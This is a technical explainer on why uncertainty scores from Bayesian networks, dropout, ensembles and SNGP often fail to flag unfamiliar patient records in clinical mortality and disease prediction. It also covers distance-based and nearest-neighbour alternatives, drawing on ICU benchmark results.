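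The details of the diabetes result support this. The model relied most heavily on HbA1c, a blood test that reflects average blood sugar over recent months. Among the people in Wakayama who went on to develop diabetes, those whom the VAE rejected had lower HbA1c than those it accepted. Because they looked healthier on this test, the model would have tended to rank their risk too low, so removing them raises the AUROC. Withholding a falsely reassuring prediction helps only if the clinic then assesses the person in another way. The clinic would need to do this for everyone the VAE rejects, or 311 of every 1,000 people tested.

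## Why the samples can agree on records unlike any seen before

In many of the hospital tests, a network's sampled predictions agreed about unfamiliar records, sometimes more closely than about familiar ones. This can happen far beyond the training data, where the samples may all give a risk close to 0% or all give one close to 100%. It can also happen in the gaps between groups of training patients, where the samples may all follow nearly the same straight line from one group to the next.

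### Far beyond the training data

Suppose a network's only input is a standardised laboratory value, x, which lies between −2 and 2 for nearly all training patients. Three sampled versions of the network give log-odds of death of 1.5x, 2x and 2.5x.

| | x = 1 | x = 3 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled risks | 82%, 88%, 92% | 98.9%, 99.8%, 99.9% | All above 99.9999% |
| Predictive variance | 0.0019 | 0.00002 | Almost 0 |
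| Mutual information | 0.009 | 0.002 | Almost 0 |
| Log-odds variance | 0.17 | 1.5 | 16.7 |

The three lines move further apart as x grows, so the log-odds variance is 100 times higher at x = 10 than at x = 1. But log-odds of 15, 20 and 25 all convert to a risk of almost 100%, so the predictive variance is nearly zero. If someone typed 10 instead of 1, this patient would be less likely to be flagged. The same effect explains how uncertainty could fall when Ulmer and colleagues multiplied a feature by larger and larger factors.

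*Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) proves a general version of this for networks built from rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU passes on a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. For all records that give the same units positive inputs, the network's output is the same weighted sum of the features plus a constant. The network therefore divides all possible records into a finite number of regions, with one such formula in each.

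If one feature grows without limit while the others stay fixed, the record moves in a straight line through the regions. It can't return to a region it has left, because the regions are convex (a straight line between two points in a region stays inside it). There are finitely many regions, so the record eventually stays in one. From then on, each sample's log-odds changes linearly with that feature, and each sampled risk levels off.

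Ulmer and Cinà showed that the highest class probability, predictive variance, predictive entropy and mutual information then settle at fixed values. The proof covers any collection of ReLU classifiers, so it applies to BNN samples, dropout passes and ensemble members. Its main condition is that each output of every sampled network has a nonzero slope with respect to the growing feature in that network's final region. In one of their plots of synthetic data, only about 6.3% of the points broke this condition.

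The theorem describes a limit, so it doesn't give the distance at which a score levels off. It covers one real-valued feature at a time and does not extend to diagnosis codes or other categories, which cannot grow indefinitely. Ulmer and Cinà also left open whether it holds for GELUs, a smoother alternative to ReLUs that many transformers use.

More importantly, a fixed score can be high. In a network with one log-odds output, a sampled risk tends to 100% as x grows if its slope is positive and to 0% if its slope is negative. If a share f of the samples have positive slopes, the predictive variance settles at f(1 − f). If the three slopes above were −0.5, 2 and 2.5, the risks at x = 10 would be 0.7% and two values near 100%, with a variance of about 0.22, close to the maximum of 0.25. Even if only one sample in ten had a slope of the opposite sign, the variance would settle at 0.09, which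 would probably be enough to raise a flag.

The flag therefore depends on whether the training data clearly show the direction of a feature's effect. If high values of a blood test clearly raise the risk of death, nearly every sample will have a positive slope for that test, and the samples will agree almost perfectly on an impossible reading. A feature with little connection to the outcome may have a positive slope in some samples and a negative slope in others. So the flag may be least sensitive to errors in the features that most affect the prediction. In Ulmer and Cinà's plots, an anchored ensemble had less uniform regions of certainty than the other methods.

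Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020) proved in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* that giving the weights a Gaussian distribution fixes a ReLU network's overconfidence far from the data, and that even an approximation requiring little computation is enough. This is compatible with the previous result, although the two appear to conflict. A Gaussian distribution of slopes always includes some of each sign, so the average risk never quite reaches 100%. But if the slopes have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.41, as in the table, only about one in two million is negative. A hospital that draws 200 samples will almost certainly see no negative slopes, so fixing overconfidence in this sense does not guarantee a usable flag. With a standard deviation of 2, about 16% would be negative and the variance would settle near 0.13.

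Saturation also weakens a flag gradually, well before it reaches any limit. Toure and Stephens split their approximation to mutual information into a part for survival and a part for death. Compared with familiar patients, newborns had a survival part that was on average 2.15 times as high, but a death part only 1.30 times as high, because their predicted risks of death were so low. The death part alone still had a detection AUROC of 0.740, compared with 0.815 for the sum.

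Log-odds variance avoids the problem because it keeps growing wherever the slopes differ, and the theorem does not cover it. But familiar patients with extreme predicted risks also score highly. A hospital worried mainly about typing errors could instead reject values outside a plausible range.

### In the gap between two groups

If the samples already agree before they are converted to probabilities, changing the score won't help. Suppose the training patients form two groups, at x = −1 and x = 1, with nobody in between. Every sample fits both groups well, and the log-odds vary slightly between samples, with a variance of s² at each group. If each sample's log-odds follow a straight line across the gap, their value in the middle is the average of the values at the two ends. When the variations at the two ends are independent, the variance in the middle is (s² + s²)/4, or s²/2, so the samples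 agree most closely at the point in the gap furthest from any data.

Lindenmeyer and colleagues argue that networks tend to behave this way. The function a ReLU network computes is made of straight pieces. Ordinary training does nothing to encourage a bend where there is no patient data, and the usual penalty on large weights makes one less likely. Adam, a common training method, also adjusts weights that have little effect on the fit, so few of the random differences from the start of training remain.

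They illustrated this with clusters of points whose outcomes alternated between about 1 and −1, so that a network had to zigzag to fit them. When they removed some clusters during training, the zigzag disappeared there and the network ran almost straight between the remaining clusters. However, the illustration shows only the shape of a fitted curve, not how much the networks in an ensemble disagree. Djupskås and colleagues measured that disagreement and found that the predictions of dropout networks from several random starts diverged in a gap in the training data. Networks therefore tend to interpolate in a straight line, but how strongly they do so will vary with the network and the data.

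The same tendency affects patients who have ordinary values in an unseen combination. For example, the training data might contain patients with neither of two diseases, with only the first and with only the second, but none with both. Suppose the log-odds of death are −3 for patients with neither disease and −1 for those with only one, which are risks of about 5% and 27%. If every sampled network adds the effects of the diseases, they all give a patient with both diseases log-odds of −3 + 2 + 2 = 1, a risk of about 73%. The diseases might be far more dangerous together, but the hospital gets no flag because the samples agree.

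Ulmer and colleagues point out that a real change in a hospital's patients more often appears as a new combination of features than as a shift in a single feature. Lindenmeyer and colleagues consider unfamiliar combinations more important medically than an impossible blood pressure. Such combinations are also harder to catch by other means, because checking each value separately would find nothing wrong.

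### A proof for simple networks

With two common methods, the samples agree in a gap in the training data partly because of the method itself. *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks* (Foong, Burt and colleagues, 2019) proves limits on the variance of the raw output of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. For a mortality model, that output would be the log-odds.

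With MC dropout, this variance is a convex function of the input as long as the software does not drop the inputs themselves. Along a straight line between two records, it therefore never exceeds the larger of the variances at those records. If the log-odds variance is 0.01 for one familiar patient and 0.02 for another, it is at most 0.02 for any record on the line between them.

The result for mean-field BNNs is slightly weaker. The variance at an intermediate record cannot exceed the sum of the variances at the two ends, which is 0.03 in this example, and this holds only on two kinds of line. The first kind passes through the origin, and the intermediate record must be closer to the origin than both ends are. Along the second kind, only one feature changes and it passes through zero, with a similar condition on the intermediate record. If developers standardise the features, the origin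 is the average patient, so the bound applies to a patient near the average who lies between two groups on opposite sides of it.

The reason is easiest to follow for dropout. The output is a sum over the hidden units, each multiplied by a random output weight. If those weights are independent, the variances add, as they do in a Bayesian last layer:

Var[f(x)] = Σ Var[wᵢ] · hᵢ(x)² + Var[b]

Here hᵢ(x) is the value of hidden unit i, which is zero on one side of its switching point and rises in a straight line on the other, and b is a random constant. The square of such a function is convex, and so is a sum of convex functions. A hump in the middle would require weights that vary together, which the method rules out. Foong and colleagues stress that neither a different prior nor a better training procedure can remove this limit.

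They also proved that with two hidden layers, both methods can in principle come arbitrarily close to any continuous pattern of averages and variances. The BNN that Ruhe and colleagues tested on newborns had two hidden layers, so the limit does not strictly apply to it.

In practice, training did not find the better patterns. Foong and colleagues compared trained networks with an exact calculation, which is possible for a BNN with infinitely wide layers. Between two clusters of data, the standard deviations from mean-field BNNs and MC dropout were often about a tenth of the exact values, and adding layers did not help. When they started from weights that gave the right uncertainty between the clusters, training removed it. This suggests that both the training objective and the independence of the weights contribute to the problem.

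One of their tests closely resembles using variance to flag unfamiliar records. Starting with five records from a ship-propulsion dataset of 11,934 records and 14 features, they repeatedly added the record with the highest predictive variance to the training data. After 50 additions, the exact method had an error of 0.04, compared with 0.12 when they added records at random. For a mean-field BNN with one hidden layer, selecting by variance raised the error from 0.15 to 0.94, about the same as predicting the average every time. It selected no records from the clusters nearest the centre of the data, and a flag that overlooked whole clusters of unseen records in this way would be a poor one. With four hidden layers, selecting by variance gave an error of 0.31, compared with 0.32 for random selection.

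### Disagreement among intensive-care patients

Lindenmeyer and colleagues tested two kinds of stochastic transformer on 21,139 MIMIC-III patients. Both predicted death in hospital from 17 variables, such as heart rate, blood glucose and coma scale responses, recorded over the first 48 hours of intensive care. One was a Bayesian transformer with two random layers just before the output. The other was an ensemble of the 33 best transformers from a search over different sizes and numbers of layers, so its members differed in design as well as starting weights.

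Both predicted deaths well, with an AUROC of 0.862 for the Bayesian version and 0.868 for the ensemble, close to the best published result on the same benchmark (0.870). The researchers then removed the half of the patients with the highest uncertainty and measured how much the mortality AUROC changed for the rest.

| Score used to remove patients | Bayesian transformer | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
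| Entropy | +0.073 | +0.075 |
| Mutual information | +0.037 | +0.056 |
| Mutual information, link with risk removed | +0.002 | +0.014 |
| Log-odds variance | −0.092 | −0.056 |
| Log-odds variance, link with risk removed | −0.003 | +0.006 |

The scores' link with predicted risk could explain why mutual information appears to work and log-odds variance appears to do harm. Mutual information mostly removes hard cases at intermediate risks, while log-odds variance mostly removes easy cases at the extremes, whether or not the training data included enough similar records.

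To break this link, the researchers sorted patients into bins by predicted risk and replaced each patient's mutual information with its rank within the bin, spread evenly from 0 to 1. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk near 2% and mutual information between 0.001 and 0.003, while another 100 have a risk near 40% and mutual information between 0.01 and 0.03. Removing the half with the highest mutual information would discard everyone in the 40% group. Removing the top half by rank instead discards 50 patients from each group. The mix of predicted risks stays the same, so the AUROC should rise only if disagreement identifies worse predictions among patients with similar risks.

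Almost none of the gains remained. The ensemble's remaining gain of 0.014 may be real, but it is only a quarter of the original and not much larger than the 0.011 by which the ensemble's AUROC varied between test sets. For these patients, disagreement added very little information beyond the predicted risk.

Lindenmeyer and colleagues conclude that both methods are inadequate for recognising OOD patients. Their experiment alone can't establish this, because all the patients came from the same population as the training data. After training on thousands of similar patients, a network may have so little left to learn about a familiar patient that most of its errors come from chance. In that case, even an excellent OOD detector might not change the AUROC.

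Results on images also show that ranking errors and detecting unfamiliar inputs are separate abilities. *probly* (2026) compares uncertainty methods on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A single network did well at withholding doubtful predictions, but ensembles clearly beat it at detecting out-of-distribution images. The case against using ensembles to detect unfamiliar patients therefore rests more on the hospital tests with withheld groups and the argument about interpolation than on this experiment.

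### A field that was always blank

The samples sometimes disagree about an unfamiliar record, depending on a detail of training. Suppose the training hospital never measured a certain blood marker, so the software filled the blank with 0 for every patient. After deployment, a new laboratory starts to supply real values.

During training, any weight on this field multiplies zero, so it has no effect on the predictions. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021) proved in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* that if the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, its posterior is identical to its prior, meaning the network has learned nothing about the field. Ordinary training with a penalty on large weights instead pushes the weight to zero, so the field has no effect on predictions even after someone starts filling it in.

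If the field feeds directly into the log-odds through a weight with a standard normal prior, a new value of 2 adds a random amount to the log-odds with a standard deviation of 2. For a patient whose other features give log-odds of −2, a risk of 12%, one standard deviation either way covers risks from about 2% to 50%. The samples disagree widely, as they should. But the average risk also rises above 20% for no medical reason, while an ordinary network would still give 12%.

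| Network | Weight on the blank field after training | When the field is filled |
|---|---|---|
| BNN with an exact posterior | Random, as in the prior | Samples disagree |
| Mean-field BNN | Random, as in the prior | Samples disagree |
| MC dropout with a weight penalty | Close to zero | Samples ignore the field |
| Ensemble with a weight penalty | Close to zero in every member | Members ignore the field |
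| Ensemble without a penalty | Different starting values | Members disagree |
| Anchored ensemble | Different anchors | Members disagree |

Two ensembles with equal accuracy in the training hospital could thus behave quite differently, depending only on whether the developer used a penalty.

Izmailov and colleagues studied accuracy, which the random weights can reduce. They sampled BNNs with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), a slow but accurate way to draw from the posterior. On one set of heavily pixelated photographs, a BNN classified 44% correctly and an ordinary network 69%, although the BNN had been more than five percentage points better on clean pictures. They did not test whether disagreement among the BNN's samples could have served as a warning. If a hospital acts on the flag and disregards the predicted risk, a poor average prediction with a wide spread across samples may be safer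 than a plausible prediction with no spread.

The result extends to any exact linear relation among the inputs. Suppose the training hospital's software always calculates mean blood pressure as one third of the systolic pressure plus two thirds of the diastolic. Many combinations of weights on these three inputs then give identical predictions, and an exact posterior includes them all. If a new monitor measures mean pressure directly, the relation no longer holds exactly, and samples from the exact posterior disagree. A mean-field BNN would mostly miss this change, because treating the three weights as independent removes most of their variation.

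Izmailov and colleagues proposed a prior that keeps weights close to zero in directions where the training inputs hardly vary. It made BNNs more accurate on most, but not all, of the altered images. But it would also suppress the disagreement that could reveal the filled field or the new monitor, so developers who want a flag for such changes should be careful about adopting it. For the filled field, a simpler option is to list the fields that never varied in training and raise an alert when one of them does.

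### Would a better posterior solve the problem?

Much of this evidence seems to show that the samples agree because the posterior is approximated. In Foong and colleagues' experiments, HMC and the exact calculation gave nearly the same answer, and both gave much higher uncertainty between the clusters than near them. The blood-pressure example also favours a more exact posterior. *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers* (Raina and Schmah, 2025) adds some support from image tests with at most 5,000 training examples, in which scores from BNNs detected OOD images better than the corresponding scores from ordinary networks. Many hospital datasets are about that size, although images are a poor guide to tables of laboratory results.

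*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) argues that even a perfect posterior need not be uncertain about unfamiliar inputs. Its example is a model with only two possible versions, which make different predictions everywhere. A little data is enough to identify the right version, and this removes the uncertainty for every input, including those far from any data.

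A neural network has far more than two versions, but which of them remain after training still depends on its design and its prior. D'Angelo and Henning calculated exact posteriors for infinitely wide networks and found that, for ReLU networks, the uncertainty did not follow the distribution of the training data. Finite networks sampled with HMC behaved similarly, a result also reported in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?* (Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe, 2021). In a test on images, an exact method was less certain about a genuine handwritten digit than about a picture of clothing. The comparison used the most uncertain digit and the least uncertain item of clothing, so it shows that the two groups overlap, not that the method is typically less certain about digits.

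They also describe a conflict between predicting well and warning about unfamiliar data. On data with a repeating pattern, a model with repetition built into its prior had about half the test error of a more flexible one (0.014 against 0.029). But its uncertainty stayed low far outside the data, because the prior implied that the pattern continued. Similarly, a mortality model built on the correct assumption that the risks of two diseases add would predict well for patients with both, but its uncertainty would not show that it had never been trained on such a patient.

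These findings do not contradict those of Foong and colleagues, who showed that exact inference preserves uncertainty in gaps in the training data where common approximations lose it. A better approximation recovers the disagreement that the network's design and prior imply, but D'Angelo and Henning argue that this disagreement may not identify unfamiliar records. A better approximation also does not prevent saturation, because Ulmer and Cinà's theorem applies even to ReLU networks drawn from an exact posterior. It can be impractical to compute as well, since Izmailov and colleagues needed several hours on eight high-end processors to sample even small networks with HMC.

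In D'Angelo and Henning's simple examples, the exact method that worked best was a Gaussian process whose kernel depends only on the distance between two inputs. Its uncertainty starts equally high everywhere and falls only near training points. An ordinary ReLU network does not start with equally high uncertainty everywhere, and drawing more accurate samples from it will not change that.

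## Tying uncertainty to distance from known patients

The spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process (SNGP) puts an approximate Gaussian process on top of a neural network so that the spread of its predictions grows with a patient's distance from known patients. *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020) introduced the method, and *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness* (Liu, Padhy and colleagues, 2022) developed it further. A hospital can also keep its prediction model unchanged and check separately how familiar each record is.

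### How the variance grows with distance

A Gaussian process starts from a kernel, a formula for how closely the log-odds of two records should agree. SNGP uses

k(h, h′) = exp(−‖h − h′‖² / 2)

where h and h′ are lists of numbers describing the two records, and ‖h − h′‖ is the distance between them. The kernel is 1 for identical records, 0.61 at a distance of 1 and 0.01 at a distance of 3. In the simplest version, which treats the outcome as a number, the variance for a new record is

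var = 1 − k*ᵀ (K + I)⁻¹ k*

Here k* lists the kernel values between the new record and each training record, K holds the values for every pair of training records, and the identity matrix I allows for noise in the outcomes. The variance starts at 1, and the second term is how much the training data reduce it.

If 99 training patients all have the same h, the formula for a new patient at distance d from them reduces to 1 − 0.99 · exp(−d²).

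| | Near patient | Far patient |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the 99 patients | 0.1 | 3 |
| Kernel value | 0.995 | 0.011 |
| Log-odds variance | 0.02 | 0.9999 |
| Average log-odds | −2 | 0 |
| Risks within one standard deviation | 11% to 13% | 27% to 73% |

The near patient's average log-odds of −2 is an assumption about the training outcomes. The far patient's average returns to its starting value of zero because no training patient is close enough to influence it. This return to zero prevents the saturation seen in ordinary networks.

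Liu and colleagues give a theoretical reason for returning to 50%. If outcomes outside the training population could be anything, predicting 50% limits the worst possible error. They admit this is conservative. In a unit where 10% of patients die, a doctor who saw only the 50% might treat an unfamiliar patient as high-risk, so the software must also show the uncertainty. A developer could also start the average at the unit's usual death rate.

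### Replacing the exact calculation

This kernel works badly on a full patient record. If 588 standardised features varied independently, two ordinary patients would typically be about √(2 × 588), or 34, apart. Their kernel value would be practically zero, and every patient would look unfamiliar. SNGP therefore first runs the record through the network's hidden layers, then applies the kernel to their output, a shorter list h.

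The exact formula also requires inverting a matrix with one row for each training patient, and doubling the number of patients makes this about eight times as much work. SNGP avoids this by using D random features:

φⱼ(h) = √(2/D) · cos(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

The software draws each wⱼ and bⱼ at random once and then keeps them fixed. Each feature φⱼ is a wave across the space of possible records. Two nearby records have almost the same value on every wave, so the products φⱼ(h) · φⱼ(h′) add up to nearly 1. Distant records have unrelated values, so the products mostly cancel. The sum therefore approximates the kernel. With D features, its error for distant records is about 1/√D, or 0.03 for the 1,024 features used in *probly*. Blattmann and colleagues used 4,096 features.

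The log-odds are now a weighted sum of these features, so the Gaussian process has become a kind of Bayesian last layer. Ordinary training finds the best weights. The software then treats the weights as normally distributed around those values and, during the last pass through the training data, builds the matrix

A = I + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) · φᵢφᵢᵀ

where pᵢ is the predicted risk of training patient i and φᵢ is that patient's list of random features. The variance for a new patient with features φ is φᵀA⁻¹φ. The size of A depends only on D, and the software inverts it once. As with any Bayesian last layer, sampled predictions are cheap, and *probly* draws 100 per record.

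### Stopping the network from merging different patients

Like any Bayesian last layer, SNGP can miss an unfamiliar patient if the hidden layers represent that patient much like familiar ones. Training a network to predict death doesn't require it to separate a healthy newborn from a healthy adult if both have a low risk. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* (2021) calls this merging of different inputs feature collapse.

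SNGP limits collapse by using residual layers, which add a correction g(x) to their input x instead of replacing it. Suppose the corrections for any two records differ by at most α times the distance between the records, with α below 1. The distance after the layer is then between (1 − α) and (1 + α) times the distance before it. With α = 0.5 and three layers, two patients who start 2 apart end up between 0.25 and 6.75 apart, so they cannot merge.

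Spectral normalization enforces the limit. At each training step, the software estimates the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch any distance. If the estimate exceeds a chosen bound, the software scales the whole matrix down. With a bound of 0.9 and an estimate of 3, it multiplies every weight by 0.3.

In practice, developers usually give up the guarantee. Liu and colleagues explain that a tight bound pushes each layer towards passing its input on unchanged, which limits what the network can learn. A network that condenses 588 features into 128 numbers also cannot preserve every distance. *Can convolutional ResNets approximately preserve input distances?* notes that most work of this kind gets better results with a bound above 1, and *probly* uses 6.0 for photographs. With α = 6, the lower limit of (1 − α) is negative, so every distance satisfies it.

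The constraint still seems to help. *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty* (2021) tested DUE, a close relative of SNGP, on a small artificial dataset. A Gaussian process on a plain network had low uncertainty even far from the data, while DUE, which uses residual layers and spectral normalization, had almost ideal uncertainty.

Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, provide stronger evidence for tabular data. They kept the real inputs of 13 datasets but simulated numeric rather than yes-or-no outcomes, so they could calculate the true epistemic uncertainty. A version of SNGP was one of the two best of 17 methods, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between its estimates and the true values. A Gaussian process on an unconstrained network reached only 0.38, although its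 output layer also differed from SNGP's. Adding spectral normalization to four other methods that rely on a single network's features raised their correlations by 0.10 to 0.11. It made no difference to ensembles or MC dropout, which measure uncertainty by disagreement between networks.

### The prostate cancer comparison

In the prostate cancer study by Blattmann and colleagues, log-odds variance rose with prediction error for SNGP but fell for the BNN and the ensemble. Yet the three models were about equally accurate and equally well calibrated, with an average gap of about 1.1 percentage points between predicted and observed risk.

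The researchers measured this by sorting the men by variance and computing the log loss in overlapping groups, each containing a third of the men. A doctor who used the BNN or the ensemble to choose the most "uncertain" men to review would have picked those with the best predictions. In both models, the variance was highest for men with predicted risks near 0% or 100%.

This result is encouraging for SNGP, although the study included no patients known to be unfamiliar. Some of the link between SNGP's variance and the loss may also come from the predicted risk. For all three models, a score based only on how close a man's average log-odds was to the overall rate ranked the loss almost perfectly. SNGP pulls predictions for unfamiliar men back towards its starting average, which could tie its variance to the predicted risk. The 2024 study by Lindenmeyer and colleagues ranked patients within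 bins of similar predicted risk to remove such a link. Blattmann and colleagues did not repeat that step and don't claim a final ranking of the methods.

### Why log-odds variance follows the predicted risk

Blattmann and colleagues trace the problem to the training loss. Near a risk of 50%, a small change in the log-odds changes the loss noticeably. Near 1%, the same change makes little difference, so networks can disagree about the log-odds and still fit the data equally well. The curvature of the loss is p(1 − p), and for n similar patients this gives

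log-odds variance ≈ 1 / (n · p(1 − p))

With 400 similar patients in the training data, the variance is 0.01 at a risk of 50% and 0.25 at a risk of 1%. Patients at 1% risk therefore score 25 times higher, even though the training data contain the same number of similar patients in both cases.

The researchers call the variance at extreme risks artificially inflated, which seems too strong because a correct statistical calculation gives the same formula. Four deaths among 400 patients determine the log-odds less precisely than 200 deaths do. The variance is a reasonable measure of how precisely the data determine the log-odds, but a poor measure of how many similar patients the network has trained on.

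Converting to probabilities gives a predictive variance of about p(1 − p)/n, which is instead highest at intermediate risks. Under the same approximation, mutual information is about 1/(2n), which would make it an ideal score because it depends only on the number of similar patients. In real networks, however, the 2024 study by Lindenmeyer and colleagues found that mutual information was highest at intermediate risks, and Blattmann and colleagues also argue that switching to mutual information does not solve the problem. Their formula leaves out the effect of regularization, such as a penalty on large weights, which may explain part of the difference between the formula and real networks.

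One experiment used an artificial dataset with two inputs to separate the effect of the number of similar records from that of randomness in the outcome. The chance of the outcome changed steadily along one input, and the density of training points changed along the other. SNGP's variance closely followed the density and hardly responded to the randomness. The variances of the BNN and the ensemble followed the randomness and depended only weakly on density.

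Blattmann and colleagues explain that SNGP's variance depends only on closeness to the training data, which is exactly true only of the formula for numerical outcomes. The yes-or-no version that Liu and colleagues give also depends on predicted risk, p, because it weights each training patient by p(1 − p). If 400 training patients have the same h as a new patient, this version gives a variance of 1/(1 + 400 · p(1 − p)), which is 0.01 at a risk of 50% and 0.20 at a risk of 1%. Low-risk patients therefore still look less familiar than they are. SNGP has the advantage that its variance can't exceed 1, the value for a patient far from all the data, so a well-represented low-risk group should still score below a distant patient. A developer who uses the yes-or-no version should check how strongly its variance follows predicted risk.

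### Intensive-care records with swapped entries

Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, tested SNGP on records altered to look unfamiliar. As in their 2024 study, they trained transformers to predict hospital death for 21,139 MIMIC-III patients. An ensemble of eight transformers had an AUROC of 0.858, and an average of four SNGP transformers had an AUROC of 0.855.

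Each record was a series of entries, such as a heart rate of 88 at a certain time. In one test, the researchers replaced some of a patient's entries with random numbers. In a second test, they replaced them with entries from other patients, so each value was realistic but the combination might not be. The altered share ranged from a few entries to the whole record. The software flagged any record whose uncertainty was above the 70th percentile for ordinary test patients.

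| Altered records missed | Ensemble | SNGP |
|---|---|---|
| Entries swapped between patients | 33.7% | 22.3% |
| Entries replaced with random numbers | 1.62% | 0.62% |

SNGP missed about a third fewer of the records with swapped entries than the ensemble did. The ensemble also missed some records even when more than half of their entries were random numbers, while SNGP caught all of these.

However, the threshold flags 30% of ordinary patients. Among 1,000 patients, of whom 10 had swapped entries, SNGP would flag about 8 of the 10 and 297 of the other 990. The comparison between the methods is fair because both had the same false-alarm rate. But a hospital would probably want a higher threshold, and would then miss more of the patients with swapped entries.

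The altered records also imitate unfamiliar patients only loosely. Lindenmeyer and colleagues point out that swapping can produce combinations that no patient could have, which in practice would suggest a data-entry error. Other altered records may hardly be unusual, because replacing one ordinary heart rate with another changes little. Some of the misses may therefore be harmless.

The transformers also lacked the full distance constraint. The researchers applied it to the feed-forward layers but used standard attention, because no established version of attention preserves distances. Attention is the part of a transformer that relates entries to one another. The models then averaged all the entries into one summary, which can erase differences between patients. For example, two patients with very different histories can both have an average heart rate of 90. In simple two-dimensional tests,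 where every layer had the constraint, SNGP flagged all the unfamiliar points, including those in gaps where the ensemble had interpolated with high confidence.

### Unusual combinations at an ordinary distance

A patient can have an unfamiliar combination of values without being far from the training data. Wizgall and colleagues tested this by training models on white wines and using the models' epistemic uncertainty to detect red ones. Across all the wines, the detection AUROC was 0.976 for SNGP and 0.968 for an ensemble. Plain Mahalanobis distance from the training data did as well, at 0.982.

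The researchers then compared red and white wines that were equally far from the training data. SNGP fell to 0.547, close to guessing, and the ensemble scored highest at 0.666. A classifier trained on labelled examples of both colours reached 0.954, so the wines still differed clearly in their combinations of features. SNGP had estimated epistemic uncertainty within the white wines much more accurately than the ensemble, but this did not help it recognise the red ones.

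This seems to conflict with the intensive-care test, where SNGP detected swapped entries better than the ensemble. However, the swaps may have moved many records further from the training data, and nobody matched the records for distance. The safest conclusion is that SNGP detects distant records well but may do no better than guessing on unusual combinations of ordinary values.

Combining several SNGPs might help. A single SNGP relies on one learned set of hidden layers, so it misses the uncertainty between different solutions that fit the data, as *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) points out. Liu and colleagues recommend an ensemble of SNGPs for this reason. Lindenmeyer and colleagues averaged the variances of their four models, but this leaves out any disagreement between the models' mean predictions. Adding the variance of those means would include it with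 almost no extra computation.

### What a distance between two patients means

Lindenmeyer and colleagues used the share of altered entries as a stand-in for distance because they found the distance between real patients hard to define. Records mix categories with measurements and cover different lengths of time, and one odd heart rate is not equivalent to one unexpected drug.

Developers usually standardise each measurement by dividing it by its standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 18 years for age and 0.6 mmol/L for potassium, an age gap of 36 years counts the same as a potassium gap of 1.2 mmol/L, even though the potassium gap may be an emergency.

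Distance is even harder to scale for categories. Suppose 1% of patients have a certain diagnosis, coded as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The standard deviation is √(0.01 × 0.99), or about 0.1, so after standardising, a patient with the diagnosis is 10 units from one without it, the same distance as an age gap of 180 years. If the developer leaves the code as 0 or 1, the gap is only 1 unit, or 18 years. This choice in data preparation therefore determines whether the software treats everyone with a rare diagnosis as unfamiliar.

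Having many features causes the opposite problem, because it can hide an extreme value in one of them. With 588 independent standardised features, the squared distance between two ordinary patients averages 1,176, with a standard deviation of about 69. An error of 10 standard deviations in one feature adds about 100, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation. With only 10 features, the average is 20 and the standard deviation is about 9, so the same error is easy to detect.

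SNGP measures distance in its hidden layers, so the training outcomes partly affect which differences between patients increase that distance. But spectral normalization also preserves differences unrelated to the outcome. Loosening the bound on the layers' spectral norms lets the network collapse more of the differences between patients, and makes the distance less like one based on the developer's original scaling of the inputs.

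### Checking familiarity separately

Separate detectors, such as density estimators and nearest-neighbour methods, do not use the outcome. A hospital can add such a detector to any prediction model, including one it bought, and replace the detector without retraining the model. In tests by Ulmer and colleagues, density estimators were the most reliable at detecting corrupted values and swapped databases.

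An autoencoder's reconstruction error depends partly on how complicated a record is. If a patient has had few tests and the software has filled the gaps with averages, the record is easy to reconstruct even if the patient is unusual. A very sick patient whose measurements vary widely may have a large error even if the training data includes many similar patients.

Density models, such as normalizing flows, can give a high probability to a record that does not resemble real patients. With 588 independent, standard normal features, the most probable record has every value at the average. Real patients would be far from that record, with a squared distance of about 588, give or take 34. A record made up entirely of filled-in averages would therefore get the best possible score. Blattmann and colleagues cite evidence that deep density models can also give high probabilities to data unlike any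 in training.

The simplest approach, nearest neighbours, measures a patient's distance to the closest training patients. A fixed limit on this distance would flag many members of small but known groups, since they have few close neighbours. The local outlier factor corrects for this by comparing how closely packed the records are around the patient and around the patient's neighbours. A patient 2 units from the nearest neighbours stands out if those neighbours are only 0.5 units from their own, but not if they are also 2 units from theirs, because the whole region is then sparse.

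The benchmark by Azizmalayeri and colleagues included DUE, two nearest-neighbour methods, and HI-VAE, an autoencoder designed for mixed data types. The table gives their detection AUROCs. For the last column, the researchers multiplied one feature by 10.

| Detector | Trained on eICU, tested on MIMIC-IV | Trained on MIMIC-IV, tested on eICU | Ethnicity (eICU) | First care unit (MIMIC-IV) | One feature × 10 (eICU) |
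|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local outlier factor | 0.965 | 0.992 | 0.560 | 0.735 | 0.844 |
| Nearest neighbours inside the ResNet | 0.912 | 0.930 | 0.592 | 0.577 | 0.695 |
| HI-VAE | 0.567 | 0.688 | 0.443 | 0.791 | 0.500 |
| DUE | 0.734 | 0.982 | 0.537 | 0.598 | 0.639 |

The local outlier factor, a much simpler method, beat DUE on all five tests. DUE differs from SNGP, but this result is a reason for caution about SNGP too. The two clinical studies that favoured SNGP compared it only with BNNs and ensembles, so they do not show that it beats a nearest-neighbour check. HI-VAE did poorly on most tests, which suggests that a model built for mixed data does not necessarily solve the problem of comparing such records.

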